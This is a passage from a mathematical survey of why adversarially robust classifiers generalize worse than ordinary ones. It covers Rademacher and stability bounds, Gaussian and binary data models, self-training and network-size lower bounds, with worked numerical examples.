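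$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f_h(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, since the signs cancel on average. If the class can produce every possible pattern of errors on the sample, some classifier errs exactly where the signs are positive, and the complexity is 1/2. By a standard theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

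$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+2\mathfrak R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

When the complexity is 1/2, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound is useless. The bound is useful only if the class fits random signs poorly even after the evader has altered the inputs.

### Linear classifiers and the number of features

A linear classifier with weights $w$ labels $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. If the correct label is $y=\pm1$, the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose the evader can change each of the $d$ coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst change to coordinate $j$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so in total

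$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_{j=1}^d|w_j|.$$

The reduction depends on how the classifier's weight is distributed across the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a common choice of $\varepsilon$ is 8/255. At that $\varepsilon$, the margin falls by 0.03 if the classifier has a single nonzero weight of 1, and by 1.74 if it has 3,072 equal weights with the same Euclidean length.

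Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove that an evader of this kind never lowers the complexity of linear classifiers, and that the complexity must grow with $d$ unless $\|w\|_1$ has a fixed limit. To see why, let $\bar\sigma$ be the average of the random signs, which is typically of size $1/\sqrt m$. The evader changes a classifier's agreement with the signs by $-\varepsilon\bar\sigma\|w\|_1$, which favours a large $\|w\|_1$ when $\bar\sigma$ is negative. Apart from this change, either $w$ or $-w$ agrees with the signs at least as well as chance, so the complexity is at least about $0.4\,\varepsilon\max\|w\|_1/\sqrt m$. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives an upper bound of $\varepsilon\max\|w\|_1/\sqrt m$ on the complexity the evader adds. If the learner limits only the Euclidean length of $w$, to $W$, then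 $\max\|w\|_1=W\sqrt d$, so both bounds grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

The bound no longer depends on the dimension if the learner limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, and Yin and colleagues suggest such limits to improve robust generalization. The dependence also disappears if the evader's budget and the limit on the weights are both Euclidean, because the margin then falls by only $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

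For images, the evader adds relatively little complexity. With $W=1$, 50,000 images and a typical pixel value of 0.5, the complexity without an evader is at most about 0.124, and the evader adds at most 0.008. The two terms grow together because the Euclidean length of an image also grows with $\sqrt d$. The evader's term matters more for sparse inputs, such as word counts that are mostly zero, provided the evader may alter every coordinate. So the linear theory correctly predicts that robust learning is harder, but it predicts only a slight difference for images of this size.

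### Spectral norms and deep networks

For a deep network, current bounds replace the length of $w$ with the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate one for a network $f$ with $k$ layers of $u$ units each. Inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$, and the evader may add a change of length at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2k^2u\ln(ku)\,\Phi+\ln(km/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\right),$$

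$$\Phi=\prod_{l=1}^k\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_{l=1}^k\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples for which the correct label's score, under attack, does not exceed every other score by more than $\gamma$. The spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch a vector, and $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

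The proof adds random noise to the trained weights. If the network's scores hardly change under a lot of noise, many nearby networks would have done equally well, so the sample did not have to determine the weights precisely. The square root measures how precisely the sample did have to determine them. Spectral norms appear because they limit how much noise in one layer affects the output. The evader affects the bound only through $B+\varepsilon$, because altered inputs can be slightly longer than the originals. An earlier version of the bound had another factor for how an attack changes with the weights, which later work removed.

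With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the bound for ordinary training. A change of 8/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74, and the longest possible image has length 55.4. For given weights and margins, the evader therefore raises the main term by only about 3%. Schmidt and colleagues' network had a robust gap of 53 percentage points on these images. The formula can account for a large difference between robust and ordinary generalization only if adversarially trained networks have larger norms or smaller margins.

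The bound is also far too large. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, where each layer's weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and $\|W_l\|_F^2=100$, a margin of 1 and 50,000 images make the square root about 7,800, before any constant. Doubling every spectral norm while keeping the margin and the ratios in the sum fixed multiplies this by 1,024.

Such a bound can still suggest what to penalize in training. Jin and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise in different weights is independent and find that strong correlations make the bound larger. Adding a penalty on estimated correlations to adversarial training improved robustness in their experiments.

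Dependence on width and depth is a general problem for complexity bounds. Chu calculates that a typical bound contains a term of about 365 for a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers of width 12,288, and a billion examples. Chu's alternative has no explicit dependence on width or depth. It limits how much the loss can rise when the data distribution is within a certain distance of the sample, measured by how far the examples would have to move on average to match the distribution. But for $m$ examples of dimension $d$, this distance shrinks only like $m^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that factor is 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images.

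These bounds depend on the training procedure only through the weights it produces. They do not directly explain robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while robust training error keeps falling.

### Replacing one training example

The second approach starts from the training procedure. The procedure is $\beta$-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the trained classifier's expected loss on every test example by at most $\beta$. The expectation is over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples.

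The expected generalization gap of such a procedure is at most $\beta$. Suppose we replace the $i$-th training example with a fresh example $z$ and retrain. The new classifier's expected loss on $z$ equals the original classifier's expected loss on the original $i$-th example, because both examples come from the same distribution. The gap is therefore the average difference in loss on $z$ between a classifier trained without $z$ and one trained with it, and uniform stability limits this difference to $\beta$.

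Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example or a small batch at a time and subtracts $\alpha$ times the gradient of the loss from the parameters $\theta$. Suppose it runs on both samples with the same random order. If the loss is convex and smooth in $\theta$ and $\alpha$ is small enough, the two runs can move apart only on steps that use the example that differs, which are a fraction $1/m$ of the total. If the gradient's norm never exceeds $L$, each such step adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance between the runs. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha LT/m$, and the gap is at most $2\alpha L^2T/m$.

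### How the evader creates kinks in the loss

An evader can make a smooth loss non-smooth. For example, with one feature $x$, one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $-\theta x$, an evader who can change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ raises the loss to $-\theta x+\varepsilon|\theta|$. The evader lowers $x$ when $\theta$ is positive and raises it when $\theta$ is negative, so the slope of the loss in $\theta$ jumps by $2\varepsilon$ at $\theta=0$.

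Two runs on opposite sides of such a kink can move apart when they take a step on the same example. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=0.1$, and the runs are at $\theta=0.001$ and $\theta=-0.001$. Apart from a shift common to both, the first moves down by 0.01 and the second up by 0.01. They cross, and the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018 in one step.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, limit the damage. If changing the input by one unit changes the slope in $\theta$ by at most $L_z$, the jump at a kink is at most $2L_z\varepsilon$, so every step can add up to $2\alpha L_z\varepsilon$ to the distance. For convex losses and a constant step size, this gives

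$$\mathbb E\big[R-\hat R\big]\le 2L\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{m}\Big)\alpha T,$$

where $R$ and $\hat R$ are now averages of the worst-case training loss. Both parts grow with the number of steps, but only the second shrinks with more data. If the learner makes a fixed number of passes through the data, $T$ grows in proportion to $m$, and the first part even increases with the sample size unless the steps get smaller. Xiao and colleagues obtain a similar two-part bound for non-convex losses when the step size decreases over time. The first part disappears if the loss curves downward strongly enough in the evader's move, because the best attack then changes gradually with $\theta$. Neural networks do not generally have this property.

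Longer training also brings the learner closer to the minimum on the sample, so there is a best time to stop. If the starting parameters are at distance $D$ from the best ones, the bound on the total shortfall is

$$2LL_z\varepsilon\,\alpha T+\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{m}+\frac{D^2}{\alpha T}+L^2\alpha,$$

which is lowest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon+2L^2/m}}.$$

For illustration, let $L=L_z=D=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and $m=50{,}000$. The best stopping time is about 15,800 steps without an evader and about 400 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Unlimited data would barely change the second figure.

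Several observed effects go in the direction the bound predicts. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a constant learning rate with five perturbation sizes, robust test accuracy fell faster late in training for larger perturbations. Averaging the parameters over the course of training, which practitioners already used against robust overfitting, halves the generalization part of the bound.

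The numbers do not match. Training for 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. The first part of the bound is then 49, even with the constants above, which are probably optimistic for a network. The constants $L$ and $L_z$ must also hold for all parameters and inputs, including those that training never reaches.

The first part also does not show that a gap will remain with unlimited data. For linear classifiers with bounded weights and a loss with bounded slope, the Rademacher bound goes to zero as $m$ grows, however long training lasts. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one applies. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for some losses with kinks of this size, the parameters from the two runs end up at least a distance of order $\varepsilon\alpha\sqrt T$ apart, but networks with distant parameters can have nearly the same loss.

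### Changing the data, the algorithm or the number of learners

Uniform stability considers the worst sample and the worst test example, which can be much too pessimistic. In the threshold example, suppose the learner always picks the highest equilibrium threshold, and the lowest-scoring malware in the sample has a score of 5 while all the rest scores at least 9. Replacing the lowest-scoring malware with malware that scores 9 raises the threshold from 4 to 8, and the detector now misses malware with a score of 6 that it caught before. By the uniform standard, this procedure is as unstable as possible. On average over samples, however, adding a fresh piece of malware to the sample lowers the expected loss on that piece by only $1/(m+1)$, which equals the gap calculated earlier.

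Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, use an average of this kind. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, their bound depends on how much the slopes vary between examples and on how far the starting point's robust risk is above the lowest possible. These quantities affect only terms that shrink with $m$ and leave the term $2LL_z\varepsilon\alpha T$ unchanged. For non-convex losses, the bound is smaller if training starts where the robust risk and the curvature of the loss are low.

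A model can have a narrow robust generalization gap because it does badly on both training and test data, so the gap alone doesn't measure success. Wang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-100 by making small changes to the images before adversarial training. Stronger poisoning narrowed this gap on the poisoned distribution but also lowered robust test accuracy.

A change of algorithm can remove the troublesome term. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, introduce an anchor $u$ and minimize

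$$\hat R(\theta)+\frac p2\|\theta-u\|^2$$

over both $\theta$ and $u$. With $u$ fixed, the quadratic term holds $\theta$ near the anchor, so replacing one example moves the best $\theta$ by at most $2L/(pm)$, whatever kinks the loss has. The algorithm approximately solves this inner problem, moves $u$ part of the way towards the solution and repeats. After the inner minimization, what remains is a smooth function of $u$ called the Moreau envelope. If the algorithm solves each inner problem to an accuracy of order $1/(pm)$, the gap for convex losses is of order $L^2\alpha T/m$, with no separate term in $\varepsilon$.

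The new problem has the same global minima as the original, since the learner can always set $u=\theta$. The method changes only the path by which the learner approaches a solution, not the sample game. In image experiments it reduced robust overfitting, but a substantial gap between training and test accuracy remained. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the limited sample, so reducing it requires more data rather than a better algorithm.

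More learners help in the same way as more data. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study $K$ learners with $N$ examples each, who exchange parameters with their neighbours in a network but keep their data private. Several mail providers could train a spam filter like this. For convex losses, the bound is

$$2L\Big(L_z\varepsilon+\frac{L}{KN}\Big)\alpha T.$$

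Cooperation thus divides the second part by $K$ and does not change the first. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten learners, ten examples each and 200 features. The gap grew with $\varepsilon$ and $T$, as the bound predicts. It was also smaller when every learner could communicate with every other than when they worked alone. The bound does not explain this difference because it is the same for every network.

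### Stability of a pair of strategies

These results concern the learner's half of the equilibrium. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extends stability to both players when the opponent makes one move against the whole data set. It distinguishes weak and strong versions of the primal-dual risk, which is the sum of the two players' regrets. The weak version lets a player's best deviation depend on the training procedure but not on its actual outcome, while the strong version lets it depend on both.

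The distinction matters for a deployed detector. In the game on the real line from the first section, suppose that training produces each of the two classifiers with probability 1/2, depending on the sample. The weak version covers only an evader who knows these probabilities but not which classifier was deployed. That evader can cause an expected loss of 3/4. An evader who can probe the deployed classifier finds out which one it is and causes a loss of 1.

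Lei and colleagues analyse a method in which the learner takes gradient steps to lower the loss and the opponent takes gradient steps to raise it. If the loss is convex in the learner's move and concave in the opponent's, stopping at a suitable time gives a weak risk of order $1/\sqrt m$. They obtain a comparable rate for the learner's worst-case loss against an opponent who does see the outcome, provided the loss is also strongly concave in the opponent's move.

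### Fitting noise and the law of robustness

The bounds so far are upper limits on the gap, so the true gap may be much smaller. A result about noisy labels, which grew out of the "law of robustness", gives a lower limit. Bubeck and Sellke proved the law in 2021 for a broad family of distributions. Under this law, a model that fits noisy training labels closely and whose output changes only slowly with its input needs at least on the order of $md$ parameters, many more than it needs to fit the labels alone. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization.

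More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for predictors with squared loss. Let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the variation in labels that the input cannot predict. No predictor has an expected squared loss below $\sigma^2$ on fresh data, and an evader can only raise the loss. On the training sample, let $\hat R_0$ be the predictor's average squared loss without an evader. If the prediction changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit change of input, an evader with budget $\varepsilon$ can add at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$ to each error. Hence

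$$R-\hat R\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R_0=0.04$ and $\Lambda\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust loss is at most 0.09 on the sample and at least 0.25 on fresh data, so the gap is at least 0.16 for any training procedure. A predictor that fits the noise can avoid a gap only if it is steep. At $\Lambda\varepsilon=0.3$ the lower limit on the gap reaches zero, because the evader may then raise the loss on the sample to 0.25, the minimum that noise causes on fresh data. The result explains a large gap only where labels are noisy, and it does not directly apply to a detector's error count.

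A gap this large also requires a sufficiently rich class. More and colleagues combine the lower limit with Rademacher bounds and find that, for the whole class, $\Lambda$ must be at least of order $m^{1/d}$, the same order as without an evader. For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, $m^{1/d}$ is less than 1.004, so the requirement hardly grows with the sample. When they consider only predictors with low robust loss, the required steepness also depends on the evader's budget. If the budget is fixed, this steepness levels off as the sample grows, at a value roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

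## Data distributions on which robust learning needs more samples

The upper bounds for neural networks are far too large to show whether robust learning really needs more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved that it does for one family of distributions. For these distributions, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the number of features, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

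### Two Gaussian classes

In the Gaussian model, the labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ are equally likely. The input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and follows a normal distribution with mean $y\theta$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta$ is unknown to the learner and has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 or −1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is much larger, of order $d^{1/4}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=6$, a coordinate of a positive example has the same sign as the matching coordinate of $\theta$ only 57% of the time.

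One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses a linear classifier with weights $w=yx$. On a fresh example $(x',y')$, the score $y'\,w\cdot x'$ has mean $d$, because $yx$ and $y'x'$ have the same mean in every coordinate. The noise partly cancels over the $d$ coordinates, so the score's standard deviation is only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. The mean is therefore about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$ times the standard deviation. If $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$, this ratio is $1/c^2$ for every $d$, so a small enough $c$ brings the error below 1%.

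An evader who may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With one labelled example, the weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,\sigma d$. This grows faster with the dimension than the signal $d$, because $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ labelled examples reduces the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal is then larger than the evader's reduction once $n$ exceeds roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

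A direct calculation for the averaged classifier, with every coordinate of $\theta$ equal to 1 or −1, $\sigma=0.6\,d^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon=1/2$, gives these values for a typical sample:

| Coordinates $d$ | Ordinary error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples needed for a robust error below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 36% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 69 |

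In every row, the classifier withstands all permitted attacks on its training examples, so it solves the sample game exactly, with a value of zero. But with one example and 10,000 coordinates, the evader can defeat it on almost every fresh input, so the robust generalization gap is close to its maximum of 1. The classifier is also far from optimal, since a learner who knew $\theta$ would have a robust error below 0.5% in each row.

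Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging works for smaller budgets and less noise. When $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, one example gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$. For $\varepsilon$ between that value and 1/4, $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough. At $\varepsilon=1/4$, this is 40 examples for 100 coordinates and 400 for 10,000. The proof uses the factor of 64 for convenience, and the true requirement may be much lower.

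### Why every algorithm needs more examples

The lower bound covers every function from samples to classifiers, linear or not, with unlimited computing time, which rules out the possibility that averaging is simply a poor way to learn. It assumes that each coordinate of $\theta$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and that $n$ examples are then drawn.

After seeing the sample, an ideal learner has a posterior distribution for $\theta$, which describes what the data leave uncertain. Its mean is

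$$\mu'=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z,\qquad \bar z=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i.$$

When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the posterior stays almost as wide as the original distribution, and $\mu'$ is close to zero in every coordinate. From the learner's point of view, a new example comes from a normal distribution whose centre is $\mu'$ if the example is positive and $-\mu'$ if it is negative.

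Suppose that no coordinate of $\mu'$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The evader can then subtract $\mu'$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one, which gives both classes the same distribution, centred at zero. Any classifier's error rates on the two classes then add up to 1, so its expected robust error is at least 1/2. A classifier that gives every input the same label achieves exactly 1/2, so no higher bound holds for all classifiers.

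The coordinates of $\mu'$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which leads to the exact form of the bound. The expected robust error is at least

$$\frac12\,\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_{j\le d}|v_j|\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where the $v_j$ are independent standard normal variables. The largest of $d$ such variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, and this is where the logarithm in the simpler version comes from. If $n\le\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\ln d)$, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. With $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$, the limit on $n$ is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

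From 100 to 10,000 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ grows tenfold and $\log d$ doubles, so the lower bound grows fivefold and the upper bound tenfold. One example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. The main theorems don't specify their constants, and those given in the proofs are too loose to produce useful sample counts at these sizes. With the table's noise and budget, the simpler lower bound doesn't reach one example until about 1.6 million coordinates. The exact form of the bound is tighter. With a million coordinates and three examples, it implies that every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least 48%.

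The evader in this proof computes one perturbation per class from the training sample, without adapting it to the classifier or the individual input. These perturbations defeat all algorithms. The argument also applies without an evader, if the class mean itself moves by up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate.

### Strong and weak features

The evader succeeds in this model because the evidence consists of many weak features, all of which it can alter. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two Gaussian problems in which the noise has standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates, the evader may change each one by up to $6/\sqrt d = 0.06$. The class mean is 0.06 in every coordinate in the first problem, and 6 in a single coordinate and zero elsewhere in the second. Without an attack, the best error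 is about one in a billion in both problems. Under attack, it rises to 50% in the first but remains about one in a billion in the second.

Dan and colleagues measure the difficulty of such problems by the distance $r$ between the two class means, in units of noise, after the evader has pushed them as close together as it can. The best possible robust error depends only on $r$. For large samples, the smallest excess over this best error that an algorithm can guarantee is roughly $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$, and a practical algorithm achieves this rate. When $\varepsilon=0$, $r$ is the usual distance between the means and the formula gives the rate for ordinary learning, so by this measure evasion makes learning harder only because it reduces $r$.

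Dan and colleagues' algorithm also differs from plain averaging. If the noise is the same in every coordinate, the best robust classifier moves each coordinate of the class mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and ignores those smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, since the evader can cancel them. The averaged classifier keeps these coordinates, so its robust error may stay above the optimum even with unlimited data. Dan and colleagues also object that Schmidt and colleagues' upper bound covers only a low-noise case, while their result covers any Gaussian problem in which some classifier has a robust accuracy at least slightly above 1/2.

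### Binary inputs

In Schmidt and colleagues' second family, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is 1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each coordinate independently agrees with the pattern of its class with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. If $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%. For 10,000 coordinates, $\tau=0.123$ is enough, so each coordinate agrees with its pattern only 62% of the time.

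For $\varepsilon<3\tau$, a learner restricted to linear classifiers has an expected robust error close to 1/2 unless the number of examples is at least of order $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$. Since $\varepsilon$ is then at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, this is again about $\sqrt d/\log d$. For $\varepsilon$ above $3\tau$ (0.37 in the example), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

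The learner can remove the problem with a non-linear step: replacing every positive coordinate with 1 and every negative coordinate with −1 before applying the linear classifier. An evader who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so this step restores the original input. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every $\varepsilon<1$. The Gaussian model has no such remedy, because the noise leaves no gap between the values of the two classes.

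This suggests that robust learning should be easier on data that are nearly binary. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists mostly of black and white pixels. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds and found that the new network needed far fewer examples to reach the same robust accuracy. The original network could have learned such thresholds, so fixing them only reduced what the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholds made no significant difference.

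Binary features alone do not protect a detector. Many malware detectors record whether a file contains a certain item, but evaders add or remove whole items. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, describes one such attack that chooses which features to add by how common they are in benign files. In the Bernoulli model, this evader would flip coordinates from −1 to 1, and thresholding would not undo the flips.

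### Unlabelled examples

The extra examples that robust learning needs in the Gaussian model don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, set the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most 1/3. If all the training examples are labelled, $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{dn_0}$ of them are enough for the averaged classifier to reach an expected robust error of 0.1%. For large $d$, this number is far larger than $n_0$.

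An alternative is self-training. The learner averages the $n_0$ labelled examples, uses the resulting classifier to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and then averages the unlabelled inputs with their guessed labels. If $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ exceeds a certain constant, $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{dn_0}$ unlabelled inputs bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%. By these bounds, self-training needs 72 times as many inputs as learning from labelled examples alone, but only $n_0$ labels.

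The guessed labels can contain many errors because the final average has the form

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_iy_i\Big)\theta+\text{noise},$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the guess and $y_i$ the true label. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the factor in front of $\theta$ is 1/3. That shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. The noise still shrinks as the number of inputs $\tilde n$ grows. Carmon and colleagues prove that the factor is at least 1/6 with high probability.

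The learner needs more unlabelled inputs when some are irrelevant. If only a tenth come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, it needs ten times as many relevant inputs, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total. A mail provider has plenty of unlabelled messages, but the theorem assumes that evaders have not yet altered them. The first classifier would systematically mislabel messages written to fool it, and those errors may not cancel out.

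In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same model to argue that training a network to give consistent predictions can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning with on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples. They note that in practice such methods usually replace the unlabelled examples with modified copies of the training images. The theorem does not cover these copies because they are not independent draws from the distribution.

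### When more data lowers ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers often do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) asked whether more training data closes this gap. They used a Gaussian model in which every coordinate has class mean $\mu_0$ and noise $\sigma_0$, with weights limited to a fixed range and the linear loss $-y\,w\cdot x$. If $\varepsilon>\mu_0$, the gap in loss on unaltered data grows with every added example and approaches a positive limit. If $\varepsilon<\mu_0$, the gap grows at first, then shrinks to zero. With $\sigma_0=2\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon=0.99\mu_0$, it grows for at least the first 36 examples.

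To see why, let $u$ be the average of one coordinate over the training sample, after multiplication by the labels. A weight $w$ on this coordinate contributes $-wu+\varepsilon|w|$ to the average loss under attack, so using the coordinate lowers this loss only if $|u|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon>\mu_0$, the evader can cancel the coordinate, and with a large sample the robust learner detects this and stops using it. With a small sample, $u$ is sometimes too high by chance, and the learner then keeps the coordinate, which is useful on unaltered data. More data therefore brings the learner closer to the best strategy in the population game, but that strategy has poor accuracy on unaltered data.

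In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study the robust classifier's loss on unaltered data in the same model. They state that more data always lowers this loss for small $\varepsilon$ and eventually raises it for $\varepsilon\ge\mu_0$. For $\varepsilon$ slightly below $\mu_0$, by their theorem, the loss falls, rises and falls again as the data grows, a pattern known as double descent.

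The rising stage in that theorem comes from an error in the formula that both papers use for the robust classifier. When $|u|<\varepsilon$, the formula gives the coordinate the largest allowed weight with the sign opposite to $u$, although the loss $-wu+\varepsilon|w|$ is lowest at $w=0$. For $u=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the loss is 0 at $w=0$ and 1.5 at $w=-1$. With the correct weight, more data always lowers the loss when $\varepsilon<\mu_0$, so there is no double descent. When $\varepsilon>\mu_0$, more data still eventually raises the loss. Chen and colleagues' conclusions about growth and shrinkage also still hold, but the limit of the difference is half what they state.

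Min and colleagues also ran simulations that do not depend on this formula. They trained a threshold on one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean and noise both equal to 1, and counted errors instead of using the linear loss. As the sample grew, the ordinary error fell for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5 (after the first three examples), rose and then fell for $\varepsilon$ between 0.7 and 1, and rose throughout for larger $\varepsilon$.

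They also prove a result for a deliberately artificial example. The data lie in $N$ columns, each with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$. The learner chooses a boundary height for each column, leaving it at zero unless the training data justify moving it. If $\varepsilon>2\mu$, protecting a positive training point means lowering the boundary so far that the negative point in the same column is misclassified. Columns without training data keep their correct boundary. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error, and the ordinary error rises towards 1/2 as the sample grows. The learner is still right to move the boundary, because the evader could get both points misclassified if it stayed at height zero.

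In all these results, "worse" means more errors on unaltered inputs, not higher robust loss. The conflict can also persist without sampling error. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for some Gaussian mixtures, a simplified transformer trained adversarially on unlimited data still has an error on unaltered inputs that exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount.

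### Networks too small for the population game

A learner can also fail because no classifier in its class is robust on fresh data. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compare the network sizes needed for robustness on the training sample and on the data distribution. They assume that points from different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that the evader can move a point by less than $\varepsilon$, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. A network with about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can have zero empirical robust risk on $N$ training points of dimension $d$ if the evader is limited to $\varepsilon/2$. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 150 million.

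The number of training samples needed to classify fresh data robustly can grow exponentially with the dimension $d$, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. One construction that shows this starts with a grid of $K^{d-1}$ points on the plane where the last coordinate is 1/2, with $K$ about $1/(2\varepsilon)$, and moves each point slightly up or down in an arbitrary pattern. The plane correctly classifies the resulting points, since those above it form one class and those below it the other. However, the evader can move every point back onto the plane. A robust classifier must therefore reproduce the arbitrary pattern on the plane itself, giving each grid point the label of the data point next to it.

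A class of networks that can do this for every pattern has a VC dimension of at least $K^{d-1}$. If the networks may err on a tenth of the points, the VC dimension is still at least $0.05K^{d-1}$. Since the VC dimension of common networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, that number must grow exponentially with $d$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 coordinates, Li and colleagues' lower bound is about $5^{99/6}$, or $3\times10^{11}$ parameters, ignoring an unspecified constant.

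This bound concerns $\min_{h\in H}R(h)$, the lowest robust risk in the class, so collecting more examples cannot overcome it. A network of moderate size may solve the sample game with value zero and be close to the best network of its size, yet still have a high robust risk on fresh data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in terms of the training set. If the training set is much harder to fit robustly than to fit without an evader, robust accuracy on fresh data may have a low upper bound.

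Data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but about ten numbers can describe it reasonably well. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ and the evader must stay on it, the required network size is exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size explains the low robust test accuracy seen in practice. Their theorem only weakly supports this, because it relies on a worst-case pattern of labels, and nothing suggests that the classes of real images alternate so irregularly.

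### From a family of distributions to a real data set

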